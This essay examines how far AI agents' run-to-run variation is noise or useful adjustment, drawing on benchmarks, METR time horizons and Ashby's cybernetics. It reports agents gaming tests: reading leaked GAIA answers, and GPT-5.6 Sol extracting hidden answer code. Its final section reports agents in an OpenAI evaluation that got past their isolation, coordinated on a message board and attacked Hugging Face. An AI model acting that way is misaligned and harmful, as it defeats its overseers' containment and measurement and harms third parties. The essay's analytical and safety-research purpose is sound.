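Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, and sometimes more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that weak models fail consistently.

The four most accurate agents on the leaderboard, which solve 75% to 80% of tasks, have the four highest scores for outcome consistency. The least accurate agent solves 16.7%, yet it has the fifth-highest score, 0.80. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that solves about half of the tasks.

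Part of this follows from the formula. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would score 0.2 over five runs, as the coin-tosser did. An agent with a 16.7% chance would score about 0.56 because most pairs of runs would both fail, even though its successes would be just as random. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this is only partly true of outcome consistency. They also cite consistent failure to explain why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on easier ones.

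*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends a measure that takes accuracy into account, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It divides the variance of all the results into two parts. Between-task variance exists because the agent does better on some tasks than on others, and within-task variance exists because the agent gets different results on the same task:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

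$\sigma_b^2$ is the between-task variance and $\sigma_w^2$ is the within-task variance. Agent A has an ICC of 1, since all its variance lies between tasks, and agent B has an ICC of 0. The agent with a 16.7% chance of solving each task also correctly gets 0.

However, the ICC depends on the choice of tasks. An agent that solved every task 95% of the time would also have an ICC of 0, because no task would be harder for it than any other. Yet most users would call that agent fairly consistent, and its outcome consistency would be 0.81. If testers publish the success rate for each task, readers can calculate whichever measure suits their purpose.

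### Whether consistency is always desirable

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to their approach. One is that reliability needs no separate measure because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Below 100%, accuracy does not determine how consistent an agent is, as agents A and B show.

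The other objection, which is closer to Safety-II, is that higher consistency may conflict with what the user wants. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. An agent that tries different routes to a solution may also cope better with obstacles, or find a more efficient route, than one that follows a fixed plan. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that their scores describe behaviour without prescribing it, and that users can give a measure less weight or leave it out. They consider consistency essential for an agent that writes code in an automated pipeline, where users expect the same input to give the same output.

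The reply works for the individual scores, but less well for the overall reliability score that the leaderboard uses to rank agents. That score treats every departure from the usual order of actions as a fault. An agent that reached the right result by a different route each time would score lower, whether the route changed to fit the situation, like the nurse's round, or only by chance.

### Newer models and other tests

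In November 2026, Princeton's dashboard still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. All the newer models were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable. Reliability therefore improved slowly up to the spring of 2026, but this may not be true of later models.

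The team also found that agents could access the GAIA answers, both in a file and on public websites, and that many had gone straight to one of those websites. The team blocked these routes for the final version. Such leaks distort measures of consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that finds the answers on only some runs will seem to vary in skill.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on 19 tasks that several models each attempted ten times. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency score of 0.87. They differed more in details such as search queries, date formats and the wording of messages, where the average was 0.69. Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, found that the order of actions varies a good deal. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the order may be more stable in some kinds of work. Either way,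 a log that recorded only tool names would miss much of the variation.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, compared variation between runs with the effect of changing the agent. They set four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, in which an agent had to decide whether to use a specialist model and then operate it correctly. They tried 432 configurations on each task, varying the information given to the agent, its use of written reasoning, the instructions to check its work, the time limit and the size of the underlying Qwen3.5 model. The study produced 18,240 runs.

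About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration, more than from all the deliberate changes combined. Among those changes, the information given to the agent mattered most, more than the time limit or the size of the model. The 54% is specific to this study, because the share would rise if the configurations were more alike and fall if they were more different. Still, a developer who tries two prompts once each and keeps the one that scored higher may well be choosing the luckier run.

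### METR's time horizons

The time horizon, a well-known measure of progress in AI agents, is also based on success rates. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The researchers timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new measurements, charts both 50% and 80% horizons.

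The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, since models do better on shorter tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and then fitted a single curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. Both horizons are points on that curve, and the gap between them depends only on how steeply the curve falls, so the method doesn't support using the gap as a measure of how erratic a model is.

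Suppose an agent's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. The odds are four to one at the 80% horizon and even at the 50% horizon, which is two doublings away, so the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours. At this invented rate, its 80% horizon would be three hours.

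An 80% success rate on three-hour tasks could come from an agent like A, which always solves the same 80% of the tasks, or from one like B, which solves each task 80% of the time. METR's curve would be the same for both. Even a model with no variation between runs would have a gap between its horizons, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. Tasks within the software set presumably differ in difficulty too, though less.

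The distinction matters to a manager whose agent has just failed a three-hour task, because a second attempt will fail again if the agent is like A but has an 80% chance of success if it is like B. METR's repeated runs could help show whether real agents are more like A or B, but that would require success rates for each task, which the two horizons don't provide.

Time horizon estimates for the strongest models have also become very uncertain. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". This is mainly because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but that only five of the 228 tasks are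 that long.

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated. METR (2026) found that in one such run, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. These ranges are wide largely because of the test and its scoring, so they are not evidence that the models themselves vary that much from run to run.

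## What separates useful adjustment from random variation?

Running the same request repeatedly shows how much an agent's behaviour varies, but not whether the variation is useful. To find that out, a tester also has to change the situation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

### Three kinds of variation

- Adjustment is a change in behaviour that follows a change in the situation that matters to the task. The agent refunds a lost parcel and refuses a refund for a delivered one.
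- Irrelevant sensitivity is a change in behaviour that follows a change that does not matter to the task. The agent refunds a customer who writes "my parcel never arrived" but escalates the case when the same customer writes "parcel never came".
- Random variation is any difference between runs that start from the same input and the same situation.

This division is a provisional tool rather than an established scheme in safety science or AI research, although several researchers have drawn similar lines. To apply it, a tester first repeats the request unchanged to measure the random variation. The tester then rewords the request, and any extra variation is irrelevant sensitivity. Finally, the tester changes a fact, such as the delivery status, and checks whether the decision changes accordingly.

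Somebody has to decide which facts matter for each task. A customer's angry tone shouldn't affect whether they get a refund, but it may be a good reason for a human to phone them.

### Measuring how far behaviour follows the situation

Information theory gives a way to put numbers on this. If $Y$ is the agent's behaviour and $X$ is the situation, then

$$H(Y) = I(Y;X) + H(Y|X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the behaviour, which measures in bits how hard it is to predict what the agent will do. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing, one bit if it has two equally likely actions, and two bits if it has four. $H(Y|X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows the situation. The mutual information, $I(Y;X)$, is $H(Y) - H(Y|X)$, which measures how much knowing the situation helps predict the behaviour.

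Suppose that half of the parcels in dispute are lost and half have been delivered. Three agents might behave as follows:

| Agent | $H(Y)$ | $I(Y;X)$ | $H(Y\|X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds every lost parcel and no delivered one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decides correctly 90% of the time, whichever it is | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three pay refunds to half of the customers, so a manager who looked only at the totals would see no difference.

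High mutual information doesn't prove that an agent adjusts, however. An agent that refunded the delivered parcels and refused the lost ones would also score a full bit. So would one that refunded everybody who wrote formally and nobody else, if $X$ included the wording of the message and half of the customers wrote formally. To deal with the wording, the tester can divide the situation into the facts that matter, $F$, and the wording and other details that don't, $W$:

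$$H(Y) = I(Y;F) + I(Y;W|F) + H(Y|F,W)$$

The first term measures how much behaviour depends on the relevant facts. The second measures irrelevant sensitivity, which is how much behaviour still depends on the wording once those facts are known. The last measures random variation.

The nearest published precedent is *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), which splits a model's output in almost the same way. It separates sensitivity to what the user means from sensitivity to how the user phrases it, and uses entropy for cases such as a travel agency's chatbot, because destinations have no natural numerical order. But the user's meaning is only part of the situation, since a refund agent could understand the customer perfectly and still ignore the delivery record.

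The first term can also mislead if the facts and the wording are correlated. People whose parcels are lost may write more angrily, and then an agent that reacted only to anger would seem to be responding to the loss. The tester can rule this out by sending the same angry message about a delivered parcel.

What counts as random depends on what the observer records. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, describes a computer that reads random numbers from a tape. Its output is unpredictable to someone who can't see the tape but fully determined for someone with a copy. The seed of a language model is much like this tape. If a tester recorded the seed as part of $W$, the variation from sampling would move from the last term to the second, because it would count as sensitivity to a number unrelated to the customer.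 Similarly, a nurse who seems to vary her round at random may have noticed a patient's colour, which no chart records.

### Telling wording from chance

A model can be sensitive to irrelevant details even without random sampling. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested language models as judges that chose one of two options or neither, and added surface noise to the text, such as social-media fillers or small conversational words from different varieties of English. The researchers used greedy decoding for the models they ran themselves, so the noise must have caused the changes in those models' verdicts, apart from any effect of batching. A Llama judge changed about 12% of its verdicts under this kind of noise, while a GPT judge changed around 2%. Newer and larger judges tended to be steadier.

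As in the Princeton tests of rephrased tasks, average accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared models on school mathematics problems before and after paraphrasing. The older GPT-3.5 lost 3.3 percentage points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Mini lost 5.3, which would make GPT-3.5 look steadier, but it had mismatched answers 12.7% of the time, against 2.7% for GPT-4.1-Mini. Accuracy also stays the same when a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

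A raw mismatch rate may still mix the effect of wording with chance, because a sampled answer could have changed even without the paraphrase. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) takes several samples for each of several paraphrases, then divides the total uncertainty into a part due to the paraphrases and the average uncertainty within each one. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tests the two effects separately, with ten seeds for one wording and then 30 wordings at temperature zero. If a model refuses to answer, the study leaves its random variation undefined rather than recording it as zero, which seems wise because a model that never answered would otherwise look perfectly stable. The study's third measure is the spread between models' average answers, so it doesn't show whether any one model adjusts.

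The size of the change matters too. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that the more words a paraphrase changes, the less its answers have in common with answers to the original. A tester who changes "lost" to "delivered" alters both the wording and the facts, so they need to compare the result with that of a similar-sized change that keeps the facts the same. In the study, swapping the gender in a prompt changed a small Llama model's answers at most two percentage points more often than a baseline of this sort did.

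These categories overlap. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) points out that an ambiguous prompt can also increase the variation from sampling, because it makes several readings plausible. If a customer with two open orders writes "refund my order", an agent may choose a different order on each run. The choice is random, but much of the problem comes from the ambiguous message, and a good clerk would ask which order the customer meant.

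### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Mutual information shows whether behaviour varies with the situation, but not whether that variation is useful. Ashby's law of requisite variety links such variation to outcomes. The law is about regulators, by which he means anything that keeps important quantities within limits despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or a fencer who parries to avoid losing blood.

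Ashby describes regulation as a game played on a table. The disturbance sets the row, the regulator responds by choosing a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. No outcome may appear twice in the same column, so a regulator that always makes the same move gets a different outcome for every disturbance. Having more moves can let it reduce the number of different outcomes, but never below the number of disturbances divided by the number of moves. With nine disturbances and three moves, at least three different outcomes must remain.

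Ashby sums this up in the phrase "variety can destroy variety". By itself the phrase seems to recommend variable workers of every kind, but he also gives a version that allows for noise in the regulator. If $D$ is the disturbance, $R$ the response and $E$ the outcome, then in modern notation

$$H(E) \geq H(D) + H(R|D) - H(R)$$

$H(R|D)$ is the noise, meaning the uncertainty about the response that remains when the disturbance is known. Since $H(R) - H(R|D)$ is the mutual information between response and disturbance, the same law can be written

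$$H(E) \geq H(D) - I(R;D)$$

A regulator can therefore reduce the variety in the outcome by at most the amount of variety its responses share with the disturbance. The responses must vary, but only variation that tracks the disturbance counts toward that limit.

The proof starts with the joint uncertainty of disturbance and response, which can be written as either $H(D) + H(R|D)$ or $H(R) + H(D|R)$. Ashby's condition means that, for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so replacing $H(D|R)$ with $H(E|R)$ cannot reduce the second sum. The new sum, $H(R) + H(E|R)$, is the joint uncertainty of response and outcome, which can't exceed $H(R) + H(E)$. So $H(D) + H(R|D)$ is at most $H(R) + H(E)$, and subtracting $H(R)$ from both sides gives the law.

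How the law applies depends on the conditions. The regulator has less to do if several disturbances would lead to the same outcome anyway. A tortoise's shell, for example, reduces many different blows to almost nothing without the tortoise responding. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and subtracts a constant for it. The regulator in Ashby's game also sees the disturbance before acting, while a thermostat responds to a cold draught only after the water has begun to cool. Ashby shows that a regulator responding only to errors can't prevent all of them.

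### A dial with four positions

Suppose a dial has four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and should stay at 0. A disturbance turns it forward by zero, one, two or three places with equal probability, so the disturbance's entropy $H(D)$ is two bits. The regulator can turn the dial back by zero to three places, and turning it back past 0 leads to 3.

| Regulator | $H(R)$ | $H(R\|D)$ | $I(R;D)$ | $H(E)$ |
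|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never turns the dial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks one of the four turns at random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Has only two turns but uses them as well as possible | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matches the disturbance 70% of the time, otherwise picks one of the three wrong turns at random | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Always matches the disturbance | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The regulator that always matches the disturbance keeps the dial at 0. The regulator that turns at random leaves the dial equally likely to be in any position, which is no better than never touching it. Yet both make each of the four turns a quarter of the time, so someone who watched only the turns would find them equally variable.

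A regulator whose turn depended on the date would do no better than the random one, because the date is unrelated to the disturbance. Sensitivity to an irrelevant factor therefore improves the outcome no more than chance does. The difference still matters to an engineer looking for the cause, because the date-based regulator would show no variation in repeated trials on the same day.

The law sets a limit on regulation but doesn't guarantee that a regulator reaches it. It also covers only the variety of outcomes, $H(E)$, which would also be zero for a regulator that always left the dial at 2. Ashby assumes throughout that somebody has already chosen the goal.

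The dial's regulator needs a purpose (keeping the dial at 0), a view of the situation (how far the dial has turned) and some knowledge of cause and effect (which turn cancels which). Hollnagel's argument assumes that workers have all three. Ashby treats a poor view of the disturbance and poor means of acting on it as separate limits on regulation, and the operators at Fukushima faced both at once. On the need for knowledge, Conant and Ashby later concluded that a brain can regulate successfully and efficiently only by forming a model of its surroundings.

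### Plans and situated action

In the dial example, the list of disturbances is complete before the game begins, which is seldom true of real work. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a report for Xerox, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) examined how AI researchers of the time treated plans as models for action. She took plans to be something that people draw on while they act. *Planer og situert handling*, a Norwegian lecture note (Svein, 2023), quotes her later comparison of plans to maps, which don't control where the traveller goes.

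The alternative is what she calls situated action. *Plans and Situated Actions* describes how people necessarily respond ad hoc to what others do and to the particular situation, noticing and repairing misunderstandings as they go. The hospital secretary who phoned the physician about an unusual treatment plan was doing this. Before the call, the secretary couldn't know whether the departure from standard practice was a mistake, and so couldn't know the right response.

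Suchman's account supports Hollnagel's view that useful variability comes from contact with the situation, but it also reveals a weakness in the entropy test. A tester has to separate $F$ from $W$ before measuring anything, while people often discover what matters only as they work. The test therefore suits tasks such as refunds, where a policy specifies most of the relevant facts in advance. In less settled work, an expert would have to review the runs afterwards and judge whether each change responded to something real in the situation. A worker's request for more information should also count as behaviour, since it may be the best adjustment available.

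### How much human variation is noise?

Much of the variation in human judgement also has nothing to do with the case being judged. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calls unwanted variation in judgement "noise". They measure it with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases independently.

Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's description of one such exercise at an insurance company. Fifty underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, each priced realistic cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud. For any two underwriters, he divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* gives the example of quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200, or 55% of their average.

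That was a typical result. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median difference of 55% among underwriters and 43% among claims adjusters, who decide what to pay out. When asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, 828 senior executives gave a median answer of 10%. According to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a study of criminal sentencing found a difference of 3.5 years between two randomly chosen judges where the average sentence was seven years.

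These errors don't cancel out, because the low quote may lose the insurer money and the high one may lose it the customer. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* reports that Kahneman objects only to variability "where you don't want it", as in a court or an insurance company that is supposed to speak with one voice.

Everyone in an audit reads the same case, so differences between their decisions can't be adjustments to its facts. These differences belong in $H(Y|X)$, the part of human variation that Hollnagel's argument doesn't cover. The audits measure how much people differ on one case, not how well their decisions follow the differences between cases, so they don't show how large the useful part of human variation is. For example, underwriters who disagree by 55% may all still charge a risky firm far more than a safe one.

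The audits are also an imperfect match for repeated runs of an AI model because they compare different people, some of whom may be consistently strict or lenient. That is more like comparing several models, while repeated runs of one model are more like giving an underwriter the same file twice. And a written case removes much of what people adjust to at work, such as what an emergency doctor can see by looking at the patient or what the secretary could learn by phone.

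People are also sensitive to irrelevant details. Schneier and Sanders (2025) note in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that the phrasing of an opinion poll can change its results drastically. But they think AI mistakes come at seemingly random times and with full confidence, whereas human mistakes cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, increase with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance.

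The point about clustering seems overstated. Two runs of the most consistent agent in the Princeton tests ended the same way 92% of the time. Given its accuracy, they would have done so only about two thirds of the time if its failures had been spread evenly over all tasks, so the failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks. A user may still be unable to guess which tasks those are, which is perhaps the more practical worry.

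### When an opponent is watching

In Ashby's game, the regulator sees the disturbance before responding. But if an opponent can study the regulator's habits and then choose the disturbance, predictability becomes a weakness, and randomness itself can be useful.

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two stores each night. One holds goods worth $30,000 and the other goods worth $10,000, and a thief who knows the guard's habits will rob one of them. If the guard always watches the richer store, the thief takes $10,000 from the other. If the guard instead chooses at random each night, with a 75% chance of watching the richer store, the thief would take an average of $7,500 from either store. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy.

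But a good mixed strategy also involves adjustment, because the odds have to suit the situation. A guard who tossed a fair coin would leave the richer store open half the time, so the thief could expect $15,000, which is worse for the owner than always guarding the richer store. The guard should choose a store at random each night, with odds based on the value of the goods in each.

### Blind variation and selection

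Randomness can also help when nobody knows the right response in advance. The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, in which people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, then keep those that do. Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, writes that researchers have argued over the theory for more than half a century without agreeing, perhaps because neither side properly defined "creativity" and "blindness". He describes each idea by its initial probability, its usefulness, and how much the thinker knew about that usefulness beforehand.

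On this account, a blind search need not be random. Ashby mentions a telephone exchange that looks for a free line by trying each in a fixed order. The exchange has no information about which line is free, but its search involves no chance. One of his exercises is to find a particular card in a shuffled pack of 52. Going through the pack in order takes 26.5 cards on average. Drawing a card at random, putting it back and reshuffling takes an average of 52, because the searcher can draw the same card more than once. The advantage of random search is that it needs no memory or method, which is also why sampling helped the maze-solving models that took no account of the branches they had already tried.

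Ashby calls the random version "hunt and stick" because the system keeps moving until it reaches a good state and then stays there. His homeostat, a machine with moving magnets, worked this way. While the magnets were out of balance, a relay let through new settings from a printed table of random numbers. It stopped when a setting balanced them, and the machine kept that setting.

The random regulator of the dial could use the same method. Suppose it turns the dial at random, checks whether the dial is at 0, and if not, undoes the turn and tries again. It will need four attempts on average, but the dial will always end at 0. A single random turn removed none of the variety, but repeating the turn with a check removes all of it. The information about the situation comes from the check, which rejects every setting that doesn't match the disturbance. In the homeostat, that information came through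 the relay, and the table of random numbers supplied only candidate settings.

The drawback is that the dial stops at a wrong position three times on average before it reaches the right one. Ashby admits that this kind of regulation looks fumbling beside an ordinary control mechanism, though it is easier to build and minor damage upsets it less. Wrong tries are harmless when someone is searching a field for a golf ball, but a nurse can't find the right dose by trying several on the patient, even if she would reliably recognise the one that worked.

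## Do AI agents adjust to the situation they are in?

A refund agent that pays for lost parcels and not for delivered ones is adjusting, but only to a difference its designers expected. According to Safety-II, people can also adjust to cases that no procedure covers, as the hospital secretary did when phoning the physician. Writers disagree about whether AI agents can do anything similar.

### Three positions

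Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about resilience engineering, argues in *On variability*, a February 2026 post on the blog Surfing Complexity, that language models need variability to do complex cognitive work and will never be deterministic. Programmers usually dislike tools that behave differently each time, such as a test that passes on one run and fails on the next, but he notes that developers of language models add randomness deliberately and people prefer the results. He still wouldn't say that the models have adaptive capacity. He says technology companies keep engineers on call because even sophisticated automation eventually runs into a case its designers never foresaw, and he expects humans to remain on call for the rest of his career.

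The evidence does not fully support his first claim. Sampling does improve much model output, but the maze experiments of Pipis and colleagues suggest that better training can make it unnecessary. His second claim is a practitioner's judgement, and he offers no test of it. He is still right to distinguish the two claims, because a random draw that improves a model's prose does not help it detect that a server has gone down.

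Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that language model agents are agents in the normal sense. They list four properties that such agents inherit from their models. A model keeps no record of earlier requests unless software puts one back into its input, its answers vary by chance, small changes of wording can alter them greatly, and it knows its surroundings only through text. An ambiguous or hostile phrase can therefore change what the model takes the situation to be. The missing memory also matters for accountability, because a model asked later why it made a decision cannot remember making it unless it is given a record.

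Perrier and Bennett argue from earlier studies and report no new experiment. Their point about wording is consistent with the Princeton tests, in which agents did worse after a user rephrased the task. Their point about text seems weaker, because the physician on the phone also had only the secretary's words to rely on.

A third position is that capable agents do adjust, sometimes skilfully, but not always to what the people in charge of them want. On this view, an agent is more like Cooper's fishing skipper, who reads the sea well and uses that skill to stay out for the catch, than like a random number generator. The positions imply different responses to changing conditions. Agents that only vary should act aimlessly or break down, while agents that adjust to the wrong thing should respond in an orderly way that serves the wrong end.

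### Recovery after a disturbance

Agents in the Princeton tests kept most of their accuracy when tools failed, but the test software may have done much of the retrying for them. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) gives a clearer picture, with measures borrowed from resilience engineering. The researchers ran ten designs of agent on 400 household tasks in a simulator and disturbed some of the runs. They wanted to know how much extra work an agent needed to get back on course, which they call recovery cost:

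$$C = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r}\frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau_t^*}\,g_t$$

The sum runs from step $t_d$, where the agent leaves its normal course, to step $t_r$, where it returns. $\Delta\tau_t$ is the time the agent spends on step $t$, and $\tau_t^*$ is the time an undisturbed run takes at the same stage. $g_t$ measures how far the agent's planning, movement and risk exceed those of undisturbed runs. $W$ is the work that remained when the trouble began, so the same detour counts for more near the end of a task than near the beginning.

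In successful runs, agents recovered from physical disturbances but needed about three times as much effort, with the average recovery cost rising from 11.6 to 36.3. Recovery cost also varied greatly between designs. Reflexion and CoPAL completed almost the same share of tasks (56.3% and 55.8%), but one had 4.8 times the recovery cost of the other.

An agent can recover from a disturbance in two ways. If a cup isn't where it should be, the agent can work out where else somebody might have put it, or it can repeat its actions until something works, much as Ashby's homeostat did. A success rate doesn't distinguish between the two, but recovery cost does, at least roughly. The comparison of 11.6 with 36.3 covers only successful runs, so it leaves out the disturbances the agents never recovered from.

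### Copying earlier mistakes

Agents can also learn during a task. A model given a few worked examples in its input will usually follow their pattern without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. But as a task goes on, the input also fills with the model's own earlier output, including its mistakes.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested what this does to a model by giving it a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It was given both the list and the procedure, so it didn't need outside knowledge or a plan.

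Errors add up on a long task even if a model never gets worse. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single error spoils the task, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. The length of task that it completes half the time is then

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

which is 69 steps for a model with 99% accuracy and 693 steps for one with 99.9%. All but the two smallest of the models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got no more than 95.5% of turns right. In fact, accuracy fell from turn to turn.

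To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. They counted the turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its running total, even if that total was wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, which must be an effect of the long input. The more wrong answers they inserted, the lower accuracy fell. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at the hundredth turn when all the earlier answers were right, but they too got worse when some were wrong.

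The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that the model continues the text in the most likely way, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. In-context learning would then have the same cause, since in both cases the model follows whatever pattern it finds. Under the division used here, self-conditioning is irrelevant sensitivity, because an earlier mistake has no bearing on how to add the next number. It is also nearly the opposite of how Hollnagel describes people, who he says notice when something is going wrong.

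Language models do not always self-condition, however. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering showed no such decline, even when every answer in the history was wrong. But their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, so they seem to have avoided the problem by ignoring the history rather than by noticing and correcting the mistakes. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

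Reasoning also lengthened the task a model could do in one go. When DeepSeek-V3 was given all the words at once and had to answer directly, it could handle no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, all with at least 80% accuracy. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

Keeping a running total is an artificial task with only one right path, and the main score gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake. But Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning is also a significant cause of failure on more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA. A long task can therefore get harder for an agent without reasoning just because the agent has already made mistakes.

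### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Long tasks may also change the kind of mistake that agents make. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence. Suppose that the correct refund is $10 and three agents handle the same case many times:

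| Refund paid | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| $8 or $12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| $10 or $14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The first agent consistently aims at the wrong amount, while the second misses even though its target is right. Hägele and colleagues care about the difference because people who worry about advanced AI often imagine a system that consistently pursues a wrong goal. If a system's errors were mostly variance, the danger would be more like that of an industrial accident.

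They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 answers to each. For coding, they recorded which automatic tests each program passed. Two programs that passed the same tests counted as the same outcome, so this measure, unlike the Princeton score, doesn't penalise an agent for taking a different route.

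The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the runs of each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate. This still doesn't show that length causes incoherence, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may also take longer to finish.

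The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves if bias falls faster than variance. The researchers saw this when they trained small models of increasing size to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

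None of this variance can be adjustment to the situation, because every run of a question presents the same problem. Some of it reflects sensitivity to irrelevant changes in the input rather than random variation, since on two of the benchmarks the researchers also changed the worked examples from run to run. They found that averaging a model's answers over many runs reduces the variance, but an agent can't do this with actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

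Hägele and colleagues predict that capable systems on long, complex tasks will mostly fail in inconsistent ways. However, they worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models improve. Their experiments used models from 2025 and tasks with clear right answers. An incident in July 2026 involved newer models, runs that lasted for days, and training that was later found to have sometimes rewarded the wrong thing.

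### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the public internet. Within days, some of them had found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

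METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Random variation can't explain which agents took part, because participation depended on the task an agent was given. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of them were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Part of the reason may be that agents stuck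 on unsolved tasks kept working for longer and so had more chances to find the board.

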